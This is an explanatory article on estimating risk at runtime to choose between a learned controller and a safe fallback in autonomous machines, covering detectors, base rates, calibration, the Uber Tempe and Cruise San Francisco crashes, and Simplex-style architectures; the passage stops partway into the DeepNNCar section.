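# Estimating system risk at runtime to choose between controllers in autonomous systems with learned components

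## Detectors, controllers and risk: the concepts needed

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without continuous human control, such as a self-driving car, a delivery drone, an underwater survey vehicle or a robot arm. Many of these machines depend on learned components, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than rules written by an engineer. A typical example is a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Such a component may be right nearly all the time and still fail on inputs that nobody thought to test. Designers therefore add detectors, which check at runtime for conditions that affect safety, and keep a more cautious controller in reserve. Runtime risk estimation converts the detectors' outputs into a numerical estimate of the current danger to the whole machine, which can then guide the choice of controller.

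Engineers have long calculated risk, but mostly before a machine enters service. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025), an essay on systems that change their own configuration while they run, concludes that these systems have largely made decisions without using estimated risk, even though the risk may change during operation.

### From the camera to the wheels

A delivery robot that carries groceries along pavements and across side streets can serve as an example. Its front camera takes several images a second. A neural network, the robot's main learned component, converts each image into the positions of objects such as pedestrians, kerbs and parked vans. The performance controller uses these positions to set steering and speed, and it drives briskly and smoothly. This controller is also learned, so nobody can list in advance all the situations in which it will fail.

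The robot also has a safe controller, a short conventional program that limits it to a slow walking pace, keeps a wide margin and stops the robot whenever a distance sensor detects something close. Engineers can analyse such a program line by line. Under this controller the groceries arrive late, and some danger remains, because a slow robot can still bump into a child who runs in front of it.

Several detectors run alongside this chain. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort detectors (they call them monitors) by the threat each one addresses:

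- Some check the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the designers intend the system. They mostly apply fixed rules, often to data from extra sensors. On the robot, a rain gauge and a map of permitted streets would do this work.
- Others look for out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike the data on which the learned component trained. They might compare the brightness of each image with the range in the training set.
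- A further group examines the learned component itself, through its internal values or its outputs. Low confidence is one warning sign, and a pedestrian who vanishes from one image to the next is another.

A real robot would add ordinary fault detectors for a blocked lens or a weak motor.

All these outputs go to the decision manager, which selects the controller that governs the robot at any given moment. Switching from the performance controller to the safe one is called a forward switch, and switching back is a reverse switch. Engineers call this general arrangement the Simplex architecture. The simplest decision manager follows a fixed rule of switching to the safe controller after any alarm, which treats the alarm as if it were a measurement of danger.

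### Why an alarm is not a risk

Electropedia (2013), the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines risk as the combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. The European Union's AI Act defines it in almost the same words, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some surroundings. For example, a robot moving with a film of water over its lens is in a hazardous state, but how much risk it runs depends on what is in front of it.

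The gap between the two becomes clear when one writes out the steps from a situation to an injury. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety method behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away from the road. For dangers that arise suddenly, such as a car cutting in, they multiply four quantities:

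rate of injury = rate of the situation × probability of wrong behaviour × probability of collision × probability of injury

An alarm about the robot's camera is informative about the second factor, but not about how often people step into the robot's path or how badly a collision would hurt them. The third factor depends partly on barriers, the safeguards that can stop a threat from growing into an accident. If the robot has a brake that uses only the distance sensor, a wet lens leaves that barrier intact. If the brake depends on the camera, the same alarm indicates a much higher risk. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) make the same point about detected errors in general in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*: the risk from an error depends on the operational situation. A system that cannot tell situations apart has to assume the worst one, which reduces its performance.

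Even the second factor does not follow from the alarm, because a learned component can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues tested this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) by simulating a perfect detector, one that flags every image from outside the training distribution and no others. They measured the share of an image classifier's errors that it would stop, using 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two neural networks. The detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors when the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object absent from the training data. The errors it missed came from images that counted as familiar. It caught a smaller share when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or maliciously altered.

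False alarms can be just as common. Dario and colleagues fitted a simple detector of unfamiliar images to a network that locates runways for landing aircraft. In the heaviest simulated fog, the network handled about 71% of the images correctly, but the detector rejected about 95% of them. The detector worked as designed, since the foggy images were unlike the training set, but most of the images it rejected posed no problem for the network.

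Most detectors also do not output a probability that could be used in a calculation. *CUBICS* (2026) observes that runtime monitoring typically gives only a verdict of "violated" or "not violated".

### From a rate to a probability

Harmful events happen at moments in time, so it is convenient to measure their likelihood as a rate. The hazard rate, written λ, is the expected number of harmful events per unit of time under present conditions. A rate can exceed one, and a probability cannot, so a conversion is necessary. Divide a period t into n short slices. If the rate is constant and events occur independently, the chance of an event in one slice is about λt/n, and the chance of getting through all n slices without one is (1 − λt/n)^n. As the slices shrink, this approaches e^(−λt). The probability of at least one event is therefore

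P = 1 − e^(−λt)

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula, with t fixed at one minute, to convert an estimated collision rate for a simulated car into a likelihood of collision. The test scenes, many of them deliberately adverse, produced an average of 0.829 collisions a minute. At that rate, the probability of at least one collision in a minute is 56%.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the bad condition for the delivery robot is a wet lens and that the decision manager chooses between the controllers once a minute. Under the performance controller, the probability of a collision in one minute is 0.02 if the lens is wet and 0.0001 otherwise. Under the safe controller, it is 0.0005 in either case. A probability of 0.02 per minute corresponds to a rate of 0.0202 per minute, and for values this small the two are almost interchangeable. Over longer periods,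 the expected number of collisions and the probability of at least one can differ widely. If the lens stayed wet for an hour under the performance controller, the expected number would be 1.2 and the probability would be 70%. Under the safe controller, the probability would be 3%.

### How engineers quantify risk before deployment

The established methods are mostly diagrams to which engineers attach probabilities. A fault tree begins with the accident and works back to its causes, joining them with an AND gate where several failures must coincide and an OR gate where one is enough. *PFL* (2023) notes that the aviation and nuclear regulators in the United States require fault trees. An event tree works forward from a single initiating event to the outcomes that may follow. A bow-tie diagram combines the two, with causes on the left, the critical event in the middle, consequences on the right,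 and barriers along the paths between them. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) describes the bow-tie as in itself static and qualitative, so engineers must add probabilities before it can give a numerical estimate of risk.

Bayesian networks and Markov models are two further tools, and are more directly mathematical. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables with conditional probabilities, in which evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others. A Markov model lists the states a system can be in (both motors working, one failed, stopped) and the rates at which it moves between them, so it suits repairs and failures whose order matters. The methods overlap. Engineers usually solve fault trees that involve the order of failures by translating them into Markov models or Bayesian networks, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Graph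 Neural Networks for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024).

An illustration from Werling and colleagues shows what such an analysis can achieve. A car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 test encounters the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. A cautious estimate puts their failure probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, where the added counts allow for the chance that a sensor with a clean record will still fail. The braking decision goes wrong when two or more sensors miss together, which has probability

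p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

or about one encounter in 91,000. Testing the car as a sealed box would take around 100,000 encounters without a failure to support the same estimate. The structure of the diagram saves a factor of 100 in data.

The saving assumes that the sensors fail independently, which Werling and colleagues justify by the different physical principles of camera, lidar and radar. To extend their example, suppose heavy spray makes each sensor miss one pedestrian in ten. Even if the sensors still fail independently of one another in the spray, the same formula gives 0.028, more than 2,500 times the original figure of one in 91,000. The original figure may be a fair average over a year of driving, but it is far too low in heavy spray.

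If the robot's lens is wet 1% of the time, the average probability of collision under the performance controller is 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.0003 per interval. A design-time assessment would give this average, which is three times too high while the lens is clear and 67 times too low while it is wet. Hartsell and colleagues found some evidence of this effect in their simulations, where a collision rate recomputed for each scene fitted the outcomes better than one fixed rate. This was true even though the comparison was biased towards the fixed rate, which they had calculated from the same collisions it was supposed to predict.

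The design-time diagrams are still useful at runtime because they record which conditions matter and how. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) build a Bayesian network from the conditions identified in a hazard analysis and a fault tree for a self-parking car. They then feed the network live observations of the environment.

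### How much an alarm changes the odds

Suppose the robot's wet-lens detector raises an alarm in 95% of the intervals in which the lens is wet and in 5% of those in which it is clear. A count over 10,000 intervals shows that the share of its alarms that are correct differs from the figure of about 95% that many people would guess.

| | Lens wet | Lens clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
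| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of 590 alarms, 95 are true, so an alarm means a 16% chance that the lens is wet. The clear intervals are so numerous that 5% of them outweigh nearly all of the wet ones. In general, with π for the share of time in which the condition is present (the base rate), h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate,

P(condition | alarm) = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

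Overlooking π is called the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces the argument about detectors to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on computer intrusions and finds that the problem persists. It occurs wherever the target is rare. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies the formula to two detectors of AI-generated images at a base rate of 1%. It finds that 57% of alarms are true for one detector and 13% for the other, which has a false-alarm rate 9.4 times as high.

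The detector still provides a good deal of information. An alarm raises the chance of a wet lens from 1% to 16%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.05%.

Hit and false-alarm rates of 95% and 5% are also generous compared with those of some published detectors. In Dario and colleagues' main test, on 2,212 synthetic images of runways, the network made an error on 20% of the images. Three detectors together, one from each of their categories, caught 48% of those errors but also rejected 39% of the images that the network had handled correctly. About 24% of the rejections were therefore justified, compared with 20% for rejecting images at random. Used alone, the detector that examined the network's internal values caught only a fifth of the errors, but 38% of its rejections were justified. These detectors were deliberately simple, so the test is little guide to how well the best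 available ones perform. It does show why a decision manager needs measured hit and false-alarm rates for each detector before it can give any weight to an alarm.

### Choosing the controller

The robot's decision manager now has a probability, 16% after an alarm, and needs a way to act on it. The standard rule from decision theory is to choose the option with the lower expected loss, the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. Let a collision cost 1,000 units, and let the delay under the safe controller cost 1 unit per interval. After an alarm, the probability of a collision under the performance controller is

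0.161 × 0.02 + 0.839 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0033

which makes an expected loss of 3.3. The safe controller has an expected loss of 0.0005 × 1,000 + 1 = 1.5. The alarm justifies a forward switch, even though it is probably false. Without an alarm the performance controller's expected loss is 0.11 against the same 1.5, and the robot should carry on.

The two losses are equal when the probability of a wet lens is 7%. This threshold depends on the losses assigned to a collision and a delay and on the collision probabilities, but not on the quality of the detector. Hartsell and colleagues mention an older approach to runtime decisions, in which the system takes the action with the least risk. If collisions were the only harm counted, a robot using that approach would switch to the safe controller once the probability of a wet lens passed 2%. Counting the delay as well raises the threshold to 7%.

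The best action after an alarm can depend on where the robot operates. In a dry city where the lens is wet only 0.1% of the time, an alarm from the same detector means a 1.9% chance of a wet lens. The performance controller's expected loss after an alarm is then 0.47, well under 1.5.

| | Chance that the lens is wet | Loss, performance controller | Loss, safe controller | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
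| Alarm, lens wet 1% of the time | 16% | 3.3 | 1.5 | Safe |
| No alarm, lens wet 1% of the time | 0.05% | 0.11 | 1.5 | Performance |
| Alarm, lens wet 0.1% of the time | 1.9% | 0.47 | 1.5 | Performance |

In the first city, a robot with no detector would do best to stay with the performance controller, at a loss of 0.30 per interval, averaged over all intervals. The fixed rule of switching controllers at every alarm reduces this to 0.19. In the dry city, the same rule is worse than having no detector, raising the average loss from 0.12 to 0.17.

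The choice also depends on how severe a collision would be. If the robot is on an empty path, where a collision would mean a loss of 100 units instead of 1,000, the expected loss after an alarm in the first city is 0.33 with the performance controller and 1.05 with the safe one, so the robot should keep using the performance controller. When there is no alarm, however, a greater collision loss cannot justify the safe controller, because with these figures the performance controller is less likely to collide.

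The rule as it stands evaluates one interval at a time. It omits any danger from switching itself, and it assumes that someone has expressed the harm from a collision in the same units as the harm from a late delivery. Many engineers would resist making that comparison openly, but a fixed alarm threshold already implies one.

### Calibration and ranking

The last calculation depends on the 16% being right. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For robots that steer by camera, *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) requires that events forecast with probability p should occur about a fraction p of the time. If the robot's software reports a 16% chance of a wet lens on a thousand occasions, the lens should be wet on roughly 160 of them.

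Calibration differs from the ability to rank cases, which statisticians call discrimination. An estimator ranks well if it gives higher probabilities to cases in which the event occurs than to others. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so a badly calibrated classifier can still have a high AUROC, as *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes. For example, if the robot's software divided every probability by three, the ranking would not change. But after an alarm the software would report 5.4%, below the 7% threshold, and the decision manager would leave the performance controller in charge at a true expected loss of 3.3.

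Conversely, software that reported a collision probability of 0.0003 for the performance controller in every interval would be perfectly calibrated on average but would never give a reason to switch controllers.

Two risk estimators can rank cases about equally well and still lead to very different decisions. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) discusses two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which other researchers had compared on two million patients in the United Kingdom. Their AUROC values were 0.771 and 0.776, but the second model overestimated risk. With treatment recommended at a predicted risk of 20%, the first model would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the second 206.

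Van Calster and colleagues list changes of setting among the causes of poor calibration. For example, a model developed where a disease is common will tend to overestimate risk where it is rare. The robot that moves to the dry city has the same problem. If nobody updates the base rate in its software, it will keep reporting 16% after each alarm when the true figure is 1.9%, and it will switch when it should not. Mao and colleagues warn that the estimates of image-based predictors can also become unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, which is when a decision manager most needs them.

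Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. Given enough outcomes, engineers can rescale the estimates afterwards, but no rescaling that preserves their order can improve the ranking, as *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) emphasises. Collecting enough outcomes is slow when the event is rare, and harmful when the event is a collision. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. At 0.0003 collisions per one-minute interval, the delivery robot would need about 670,000 intervals under the performance controller to produce 200 collisions, which is more than fifteen months of driving day and night.

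## Two road accidents in which the automated response was wrong

Official documents describe, almost to the tenth of a second, two accidents in the United States in which a self-driving car detected a problem and then responded badly. In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car delayed braking, and in San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi drove on when it should have stayed still. Investigators found no sign of a broken sensor or computer in either car, so the step from detection to response is worth examining closely.

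### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, contains the car's record of what it detected.

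The driving system predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. Each class had typical goals; a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so the system predicted that they would stay where they were. Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
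|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
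| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car detected the woman about 350 feet away and tracked her until the impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed her classification, it discarded the record of movement that showed she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. Classifying her correctly would have only partly solved the problem, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk and could predict such a crossing only from an unbroken record of their movement.

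At 1.5 seconds the system planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds it determined that this was no longer possible, and its emergency rule took over. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The system then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took control. It did not alert the operator when that second began. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the suppression because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car carry out extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily.

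After the one-second delay, the system braked up to its limits only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, never braking hard just to make an impact less severe. The rule was unlikely to help in a real emergency. If the other party keeps moving in the same way, the delay increases the braking required, so a car that could not avoid the collision within its limits before the delay will be even further from avoiding it afterwards.

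In Tempe, the car travelled roughly 60 of the remaining 73 feet during the suppression. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, which is not the NTSB's, suggests that the suppression was not the most serious error. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact within its existing limits, it would still have hit the pedestrian at 32 to 35 mph, because the braking could build up only slowly. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at a speed in the low twenties, with about a third of the energy. To stop before reaching her within the original limits, the car would have had to start braking a little more than two seconds before impact, when the software classified her as a bicycle travelling in the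 next lane.

The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression might be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but objected to combining it with a design that did not brake when braking could only lessen the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. In these simulations, its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 cases and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

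The Board's probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a television show, and looked down from about six seconds before impact until one second before. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. It listed several contributing factors:

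- Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators and its lack of measures against complacency, all of which the Board attributed to a weak safety culture
- the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs
- Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing

Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn, so nobody else was in the car to notice that the operator was looking away.

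After the accident, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake without delay, even when braking could only soften an impact. In Uber's simulation of the accident, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so its report is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

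### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the events in a partly redacted review that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The robotaxi hit the woman at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

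Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains how the car chose its response to a collision. A collision detection subsystem assessed who or what was involved, where the impact had occurred and how severe it seemed. The car would then pull over out of traffic in many cases and stay where it was in others.

The subsystem located the impact using the tracked positions of objects just beforehand. Exponent found that the lidar sensors had almost no view of the woman at that point, apart from a raised leg bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car and classified the collision as a side impact. A side impact called for a milder response than a frontal one, so the car carried out an "outermost lane stop" instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost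 lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not accept the position as a suitable place to stop.

The car had also stopped classifying the woman as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this did not affect the response. After a collision, the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a person. Cruise's design protected the decision from the kind of labelling error that occurred in Tempe, but the decision still depended on a single estimate of where the impact had been.

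The system never recognised that a person was under the car, but a check on the wheels eventually stopped it. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, one wheel turned differently from the others, and the car entered a degraded state 5.8 seconds after the impact. It stopped three seconds later. According to the law firm's report in the same filing, Cruise's software could otherwise have kept driving for up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over.

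Engineers call the state that a self-driving car tries to reach after a failure a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the term means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the minimum. Pulling over can prevent a second collision and clear the road, but moving the car is dangerous if someone may be trapped. A fallback action therefore has its own risk, which depends on the situation.

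Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for remote assistance. Cruise's remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. He suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that was quick to move. He also recommends treating the company's documents with caution, assuming that they present Cruise as favourably as possible.

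The recall covered 950 units of the driving software and updated the collision detection subsystem. Cruise said that a car with the new version would have stayed still in the same accident, but the filing does not describe the new decision rule. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the agency's investigation after Cruise had stopped operating.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) also estimates that, with the old software, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles. At a constant rate, the probability of at least one such collision in five million miles would be 39% if they occurred once every 10 million miles and 5% if they occurred once every 100 million, so the accident fits the higher rate better. Neither rate would have helped the car decide whether to pull over, because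 both are averages over millions of miles of ordinary driving. That decision required the probability that someone was underneath the car just after it had hit a person.

### What the decisions needed

The investigators did not examine whether an explicit risk estimate would have led to better decisions. The following analysis is an inference from their timelines.

In Tempe, the decision manager needed a probability of collision that would survive a change of label. One way to obtain it is to keep several classes in play and average over them:

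P(enters lane) = sum over classes of P(class) × P(enters lane | class, earlier movement)

In an invented example, the software gives a 30% probability each to vehicle, bicycle and other (an unknown object), and 10% to pedestrian. Given the sideways movement so far, the chance of entering the car's lane is 10% for a vehicle, 50% for a bicycle or an unknown object, and 90% for a pedestrian. The overall probability is then 42%, and it would make sense at least to slow down, since little is lost if the object turns out to be harmless. If the software becomes more confident that the object is a bicycle, and the probabilities change to 60% bicycle, 20% other, 10% vehicle and 10% pedestrian, the result rises to 50%. Uber's software instead went back to assuming a stationary object at every change of label except the last, which came only 1.2 seconds before impact.

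The second requirement was an estimate of how much harm each possible response could cause. Uber had reason to worry about unnecessary braking. Before Tempe, its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and 25 of these were crashes in which another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB does not link them to sudden braking. Cruise later recalled its software because of unnecessary braking. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists 1,194 units, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* states that unexpected braking may increase the risk of a rear-end collision. But a fixed one-second suppression does not account for whether anyone is following closely, which affects the harm from braking, or for what is ahead, which affects the harm from not braking.

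Delay also has very different consequences in the two accidents. In Tempe, waiting a second to confirm the alarm used up most of the distance in which braking could have helped. In San Francisco, the car had already stopped, and waiting a few more seconds would have let remote staff see the scene while the car briefly obstructed the road. A decision manager could treat the two situations differently if it counted waiting as an option with its own expected loss.

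Cruise's decision manager also needed an estimate of how uncertain the "side impact" classification was. If dragging a trapped person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should pull over only when the probability that someone is underneath is below 0.1%. A classification based on a glimpse of one leg could hardly justify that much confidence. The subsystem passed on only the most likely impact location, so the decision manager could not account for the uncertainty when choosing a response.

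### What a risk estimate would not have fixed

A risk estimate is unreliable if its inputs are wrong. If Cruise's software had calculated the probability of a trapped person from the same faulty track, it might have produced a very low number and pulled over anyway. To avoid this, it would have needed either independent evidence or a record of how often the tracking fails at close range. A side camera provided some independent evidence, because it showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not classify or track them. Similarly, averaging over classes would have helped little in Tempe if the model had assigned almost no probability to anyone crossing away from a crosswalk.

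A runtime risk estimate also would not have made the operator watch the road, restored Volvo's automatic braking or improved Uber's supervision. Engineers could have included operator inattention in the calculation only if they had measured how often operators looked away. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings.

Calibration would also have been difficult. At Cruise's estimated rate, it would take between 2 billion and 20 billion miles to collect the 200 events that Van Calster and colleagues cite as a minimum for a precise calibration curve. Engineers would have to rely mainly on simulations and staged tests, which cover only situations that someone thought to include. Koopman reports that Cruise's staff said they could not reasonably have expected a pedestrian to fly over an adjacent car into the robotaxi's lane.

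## The Simplex architecture and the DeepNNCar experiment

Collisions are too rare for engineers to measure their probability easily. The Simplex architecture instead checks whether the safe controller could still keep the machine safe if it took over now. This check uses a model of how the machine moves, so it doesn't require accident counts. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) repeats a common comparison to a driving instructor's car, in which the student may drive as long as the instructor can still intervene using a second steering wheel and set of brakes.

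### The recoverable set and the forward switch

The recoverable set contains every state from which the safe controller can bring the machine to safety without breaking a safety limit on the way. When the delivery robot approaches a wall, its state is its distance d from the wall and its speed v. If the safe controller brakes at a constant rate a, the robot needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so the recoverable set consists of the states in which

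v²/2a ≤ d

Let the robot move at 2 m/s and brake at 2 m/s², so that it needs 1 metre. The decision manager repeats these steps in every control cycle, here a tenth of a second:

1. It reads the state from the sensors, say 1.1 metres and 2 m/s.
2. It receives a command from the performance controller, say to hold the speed.
3. It predicts the state at the end of the cycle, which is 0.9 metres and 2 m/s.
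4. It checks whether the predicted state is in the recoverable set. At 0.9 metres it is not.
5. It rejects the command and makes a forward switch while the robot still has room to stop. If the predicted state had passed the check, the command would have gone to the motors.

Checking only for a collision in the next cycle would come too late, because at 0.9 metres the robot has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop.

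Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied this method to a pole that a motor keeps upright by swinging the arm that carries it. The performance controller is a small neural network, and the safe controller is a conventional linear one. The state x has four components, the angles of the arm and the pole and the speed of each. Nesti and colleagues approximate the recoverable set by an ellipsoid, the states for which

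xᵀPx < 1

where P is a four-by-four matrix of constants. With only the pole's lean θ and its speed ω, and with invented constants, the condition might be 25θ² + 10θω + 4ω² < 1. A pole that leans by 0.1 radians (about 6°) and is falling further at 0.3 radians per second scores 0.91, close to the limit. A pole with the same lean that is swinging back at the same speed scores 0.31.

The safe controller takes over when the score reaches 1, and the network regains control once the score falls below 0.1. The gap between these thresholds stops control from switching rapidly back and forth. In a test, someone pushed the pole hard, the score rose, and the safe controller steadied the pole before the network resumed control.

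Nesti and colleagues call the score a sort of "instability index", but it is not a probability, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of a fall. According to the model, the safe controller will succeed from anywhere inside the ellipsoid. The ellipsoid covers only part of the true recoverable set, so the model cannot be used to tell whether the controller would succeed from outside it. The test also leaves out how likely the performance controller is to make a mistake, how much harm would follow and the drawbacks of switching. A decision manager would need a quantity such as the collision rate that Hartsell and colleagues compute from bow-tie diagrams to weigh these factors.

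The classic test does not use detectors either. A wet lens affects the score only if it changes the estimated position or speed, and that change may make the situation look safer than it is.

### How engineers compute the set

Suppose that the machine's motion under the safe controller follows the linear equation ẋ = Ax. Engineers look for a matrix P that makes the score V = xᵀPx fall over time. The rate of change of V is

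xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x

which is negative in every state except the resting point if AᵀP + PA is negative definite, the matrix counterpart of a negative number. This condition is a linear matrix inequality. Software can solve it and pick the largest ellipsoid that respects the machine's limits. From then on, a state inside the ellipsoid can only move inwards. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, note that such a calculation can produce both the safe controller and the switching test when the motion and the limits are linear, but that no direct method exists when either is nonlinear.

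Reachability analysis can handle nonlinear motion. It computes every state the machine could reach within a given time, allowing for errors in its sensors and its model. Musau and colleagues used it on a one-tenth-scale racing car. Their software computes the region the car could occupy under the performance controller, and the region an opponent could occupy if it kept its speed and direction. If the car's region touches an obstacle or the opponent's region, the safe controller takes over.

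The computed region must contain the true one to be trustworthy. Small overestimates accumulate from step to step, so the car may switch controllers earlier than it needs to. The method also gives a remote possibility of collision the same weight as a near certainty.

Some dangers are difficult to express in equations, so Nesti and colleagues set speed limits by experiment for a small rover that drives along corridors. The limits are 1.5 m/s and then 1 m/s as the lidar distances shrink, and the rover stops in the innermost zone. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the software triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. In another test, a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands, and the limits restrained the rover until it finished the course. These demonstrations were not repeated enough times to estimate a failure rate.

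### Black-Box Simplex

The classic design requires engineers to prove in advance that the safe controller works. Black-Box Simplex, the design of Mehmood and colleagues, replaces that proof with checks at runtime. The decision manager always holds a stored plan, a sequence of commands that it has already checked. The plan ends in behaviour that can safely continue forever, such as standing at the roadside or, for aircraft, flying in separate circles. Each cycle has five steps:

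1. The performance controller proposes one command.
2. The safe controller adds further commands that should lead to lasting safety.
3. The decision manager simulates the whole sequence or, if the model includes uncertainty, computes the reachable states.
4. If the sequence passes, it replaces the stored plan, and the machine carries out its first command, which came from the performance controller.
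5. If the sequence fails or the check takes too long, the machine carries out the next command of the old plan.

The machine starts with a safe plan, and only another safe plan can replace it, so the machine always has one, even when both controllers are wrong. This safety proof assumes that the check is correct and that the model, including its bounds on disturbances, is accurate.

Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16 aircraft that all fly towards the centre of a circle. The safe controller was a set of collision-avoidance neural networks that other researchers had designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone allowed two to pass within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the planes made wide detours under the networks alone and kept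 a separation of 5,342 feet, while Black-Box Simplex allowed flatter paths and a separation of 1,600 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet.

That last result passed by six inches. A separation of 1,499.5 feet would have failed, although the risk is practically the same. The check also treats a separation of 5,342 feet the same as one that barely passes, even though the larger separation leaves room for much more error in the aircraft's estimated positions.

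### The weighted version on DeepNNCar

The machine needs a fallback controller that works, but the safe controller in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues, 2019) was unreliable at higher speeds. The paper's robot, DeepNNCar, is a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car with a camera and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Its task was to drive quickly around an indoor track without leaving it.

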